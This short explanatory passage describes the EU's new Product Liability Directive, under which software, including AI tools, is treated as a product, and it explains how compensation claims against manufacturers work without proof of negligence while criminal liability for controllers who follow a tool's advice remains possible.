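European law is moving part of the cost of injuries to manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI tool will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the tool was defective and caused the injury. The directive deals only with compensation, so a prosecutor could still charge the controller who accepted the tool's advice.
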